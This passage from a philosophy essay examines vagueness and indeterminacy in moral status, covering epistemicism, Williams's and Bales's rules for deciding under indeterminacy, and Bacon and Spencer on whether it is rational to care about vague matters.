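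Barney knows where the cutoff for "rich" is, so he has no trouble with borderline cases. His neighbors, who know nothing about his scheme, hesitate over people with about $40,000, just as we do. Even a neighbor who correctly believes that the cutoff is $40,000 does not know it. Williamson would normally explain this ignorance by saying that "rich" could easily have referred to something slightly different, but Barney's scheme prevents that. If something else explains his neighbors' ignorance, it may explain ours too, and Williamson's explanation would be unnecessary.

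Domosławski offers epistemicists four replies. They could insist that Barney might easily have chosen another figure. But Williamson himself thinks we have to rely on our judgments about knowledge to say which possibilities are close enough to matter. They could instead say that "rich" is no longer vague in this community, and that the neighbors make an understandable mistake in thinking it is. The neighbors would know the cutoff if Barney announced his scheme and the figure.

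Another reply changes the theory of knowledge so that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would be true in all relevant normal circumstances. The reference of "rich" normally shifts with usage, even though Barney prevents this, just as a vase is fragile even if a god stops it from ever breaking. Domosławski thinks this reply could solve the puzzle but is not convinced by the approach in general.

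The remaining reply, the most interesting for moral words, is that we are ignorant because our methods are unreliable. Suppose someone glances at a tree and correctly guesses that it has exactly 10,000 leaves. She doesn't know the number, even if the tree could not easily have had a different one, because the same glance could easily have led her to guess 10,001. Barney's neighbor could likewise have guessed a different figure. If this explains his ignorance, an epistemicist does not need every vague word to be shifty. The epistemicist could accept that "full moral status" is stable and say that our ways of locating its boundary are too unreliable to give us knowledge.

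However, Schoenfield could reply, as she does to the classical magnets view, that this would be ordinary ignorance and not vagueness.

An artificial system that knew every fact about usage, and how usage determines reference, might still face borderline cases, depending on the source of the vagueness. If epistemicism is true and "full moral status" is shifty, the system would know where the boundary lies, and Cheryl could ask it instead of the anthropologist. On a semantic account, it would know only that usage leaves stages 40 to 60 open. On a worldly account, no fact about usage could settle whether the being has full moral status at stage 50.

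A system that took part in enough conversations could even copy Barney and hold the phrase "full moral status" to an exact cutoff. A realist would see this as a hidden kind of stipulation that doesn't change what anyone owes the being.

### Acting when it is unsettled what one ought to do

Better concepts may therefore leave Jack with a decision that nothing settles. Williams surveys possible rules for such decisions. In one of his examples, you told Mary at a party that you would vote for her, but you later learned that Fred's policies are much better. You remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were drunk enough to make it a borderline case of promising. If you ought to vote for Mary only if you promised to, it is indeterminate whether you ought to, but you still need advice you can follow.

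One approach treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. This seems odd at first, because someone who knows there is no fact about whether she promised has nothing left to find out. Epistemicists can explain the uncertainty, since they think there is a fact, but Williams objects that their theory requires moral words to be shifty. He thinks the most promising version of this approach takes the worldly account he developed with Barnes and adds that we should have ordinary uncertainty about unsettled matters.

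It then matters whether we are uncertain about facts or about values. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if a borderline condition holds and 0 if it does not, and you are equally confident of each. If you are uncertain about a fact, you can average 1 and 0 to get an expected value of 0.5, so you should prefer an alternative worth 0.8. But Williams thinks that uncertainty about values should not affect the calculation. On this view, if you are uncertain about values, you cannot tell whether the outcome is worth 1 or 0, so you cannot tell whether to prefer the alternative.

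Williams is inclined to treat indeterminacy in the moral code as factual uncertainty, although he knows of no compelling argument either way. At stage 50, it looks more like uncertainty about values, because Jack knows everything about the being's body and mind and is unsure only how much development matters. If it is uncertainty about values, this approach gives him no advice he can use.

Another approach revises classical logic or its theory of truth. Williams illustrates it with a bowerbird that values only blue objects. The bird can peck to the right and create one blue object, or peck to the left and create two borderline blue ones. Suppose that an object adds value only to the extent that it is *true* that it is blue:

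| If "this is blue" is, for each borderline object | Value of the two objects | Where to peck |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | Right |
| Both true and false | 2 | Left |
| True to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | Left |
| True to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | Right |

What the bird should do is settled in every row, although whether the objects are blue is not. A moral theory could similarly settle what we should do by protecting a being only if it is true that the being has full moral status. But whether Jack may switch off the incubator at stage 50 would then depend on an abstract theory of truth. He could switch it off if borderline claims are neither true nor false, but not if they are both true and false.

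This method does not remove every unsettled "ought," because how to weigh one kind of value against another may also be unsettled. For the cases that remain, Williams thinks degrees of truth work best. Suppose you promised to bring something blue and can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon. The best rules Williams finds for the other two theories allow the fork, but a rule of choosing whatever is permissible to the highest degree favors the spoon. He adds that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible, is mistaken.

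Williams also describes an approach he calls "mind making," which keeps classical logic. When nothing settles whether you promised, you have to judge one way or the other and act on that judgment. Your choice is permissible, in the sense relevant to decisions, as long as it is not determinately wrong. Anyone who criticized you for breaking a promise would have to take a side on the same unsettled question.

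You also have to stick to your judgment in later cases. Williams, in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, imagines the entirely self-interested Alpha, who can invest a little money to benefit Omega greatly. It is indeterminate whether Alpha will survive as Omega. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Alpha refuses to pay $1 to give Omega $100 because he judges that Omega will be someone else. Later he pays $50 to give Omega $100 because he now judges that he will be Omega. He would have done better to accept the first offer and refuse the second, whether or not he survives as Omega.

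If Jack decides that one being at stage 50 lacks full moral status, he has to treat the next being at that stage the same way. He is making a judgment about the being, not defining a phrase, so although his decision resembles stipulating a boundary, it is unsettled whether his judgment is correct. Williams thinks such choices should make us uneasy, because we could just as easily have made the opposite judgment, which we now consider mistaken. Even if we acted rightly, our process was unreliable, like a faulty coffee machine that sometimes makes good coffee.

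### Bales's counterexample

Adam Bales argues that Williams's rule permits too much. On this rule, if no option is determinately permissible, we may choose any option that is indeterminately permissible. Bales also criticizes a rule he finds implicit in Susanna Rinard's work, on which there is no fact about whether an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing.

In his example, Alice enters a cabinet and After-Alice comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alice wants money for herself and hates her brother Bob. She would rather he stayed poor, unless she had to watch him receive money, in which case family duty would make her value his gain as much as her own. She doesn't care how much money anyone else has. She ranks her three options as follows:

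| Option | If After-Alice is Alice | If After-Alice is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| After-Alice receives $20,000 | Second | Tied for first |
| After-Alice receives $1 | Last | Tied for first |
| After-Alice watches Bob receive $100,000 | First | Last |

Each option comes first, or ties for first, in one column, so each is indeterminately permissible. Williams's rule therefore allows Alice to choose the $1, and Rinard's implies there is no fact about whether she should. But the $1 is clearly a bad choice, because the $20,000 is better if After-Alice is Alice and no worse if she is not. Bales concludes that we should never choose an option if another is at least as good on every way of making the unsettled matter precise and better on at least one.

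It is harder to say whether we may compromise. Suppose Jack's hospital has one machine, which can keep the being at stage 50 alive, relieve another patient's severe pain, or do both jobs less well. Saving the being is best if it has full moral status, and helping the patient is best if it doesn't. Sharing the machine comes second either way. One view is that sharing is wrong because it is determinately not the best option. Another is that it is a sensible way to avoid the worst result. Bales leaves this open, but he suggests that anyone who accepts such compromises should add up each option's value over all the ways of making the matter precise and choose the option with the highest total.

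An artificial system could easily do this addition, but only if someone first gave it exact values for the options. Adding the values also gives equal weight to each way of making the matter precise, so it relies on the same kind of assumption as counting the 22 candidates does.

Williams says we ultimately need one theory for people who face both indeterminacy and ordinary ignorance. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross propose a view meant to cover both. On their view, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected value relative to permissible preferences.

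### Is it rational to care about what is left?

According to Andrew Bacon, once Jack knows all the precise facts about the being, it is irrational for him to care about any vague question that remains. Bacon thinks vagueness belongs to propositions, the things we believe and desire, and that a proposition is vague if and only if it is irrational to care about it for its own sake. In *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, Spencer (2022) argues that if there are vague propositions, we can rationally care about some of them for their own sake.

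Spencer uses the example of a skydiver to explain what it is to care about something for its own sake. The skydiver cares whether an expert packed her parachute, but only because she cares whether it will work. Once she knows that it will work, it would be irrational to keep caring who packed it. Bacon thinks we should treat vague matters the same way. For example, it is irrational to prefer counting as rich to not counting as rich if your money, prices, your standing relative to others and the way people treat you would all be the same. You may still be uncertain whether you are rich, but you should not care.

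This view has surprising consequences, because philosophers often say that pleasure, love, knowledge and beauty are worth caring about for their own sake, yet all of them have borderline cases. Spencer is not convinced by the most obvious objection to Bacon, that it is surely rational to care whether there is pain. Suppose the most painful feeling in some situation is a borderline case of pain, and it is settled exactly how painful it is. Whether it counts as pain then depends only on where the threshold for pain lies. It would be bizarre to want the threshold to be higher just so that the same feeling no longer counted. We can care about how painful the feeling is instead. Spencer offers truth as a different example of something we can rationally care about even if it is vague.

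On some views, moral status is like pain. If it is settled exactly what we may do to the being at stage 50, we can care about that, and it would be odd to care also whether this much protection counts as "full." But if the indeterminacy is in the world, it may be unsettled whether killing the being would wrong it, and Jack may have no exact moral fact to care about instead. Bacon's principle would then imply that it is irrational for Jack, who knows every precise fact about the being, to care intrinsically about whether he would be wronging it.

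A robust realist will find this very hard to accept, since she thinks wronging someone is among the most important things a person can do, so she has reason to side with Spencer. An epistemicist can reject the principle more easily, and Bacon himself says we would have no reason to accept it if vagueness were only a kind of ignorance. Bacon could reply that Jack should care about what the being feels and how its life could go, which the artificial system can describe exactly. But Jack could not work out from these concerns whether to switch off the incubator.
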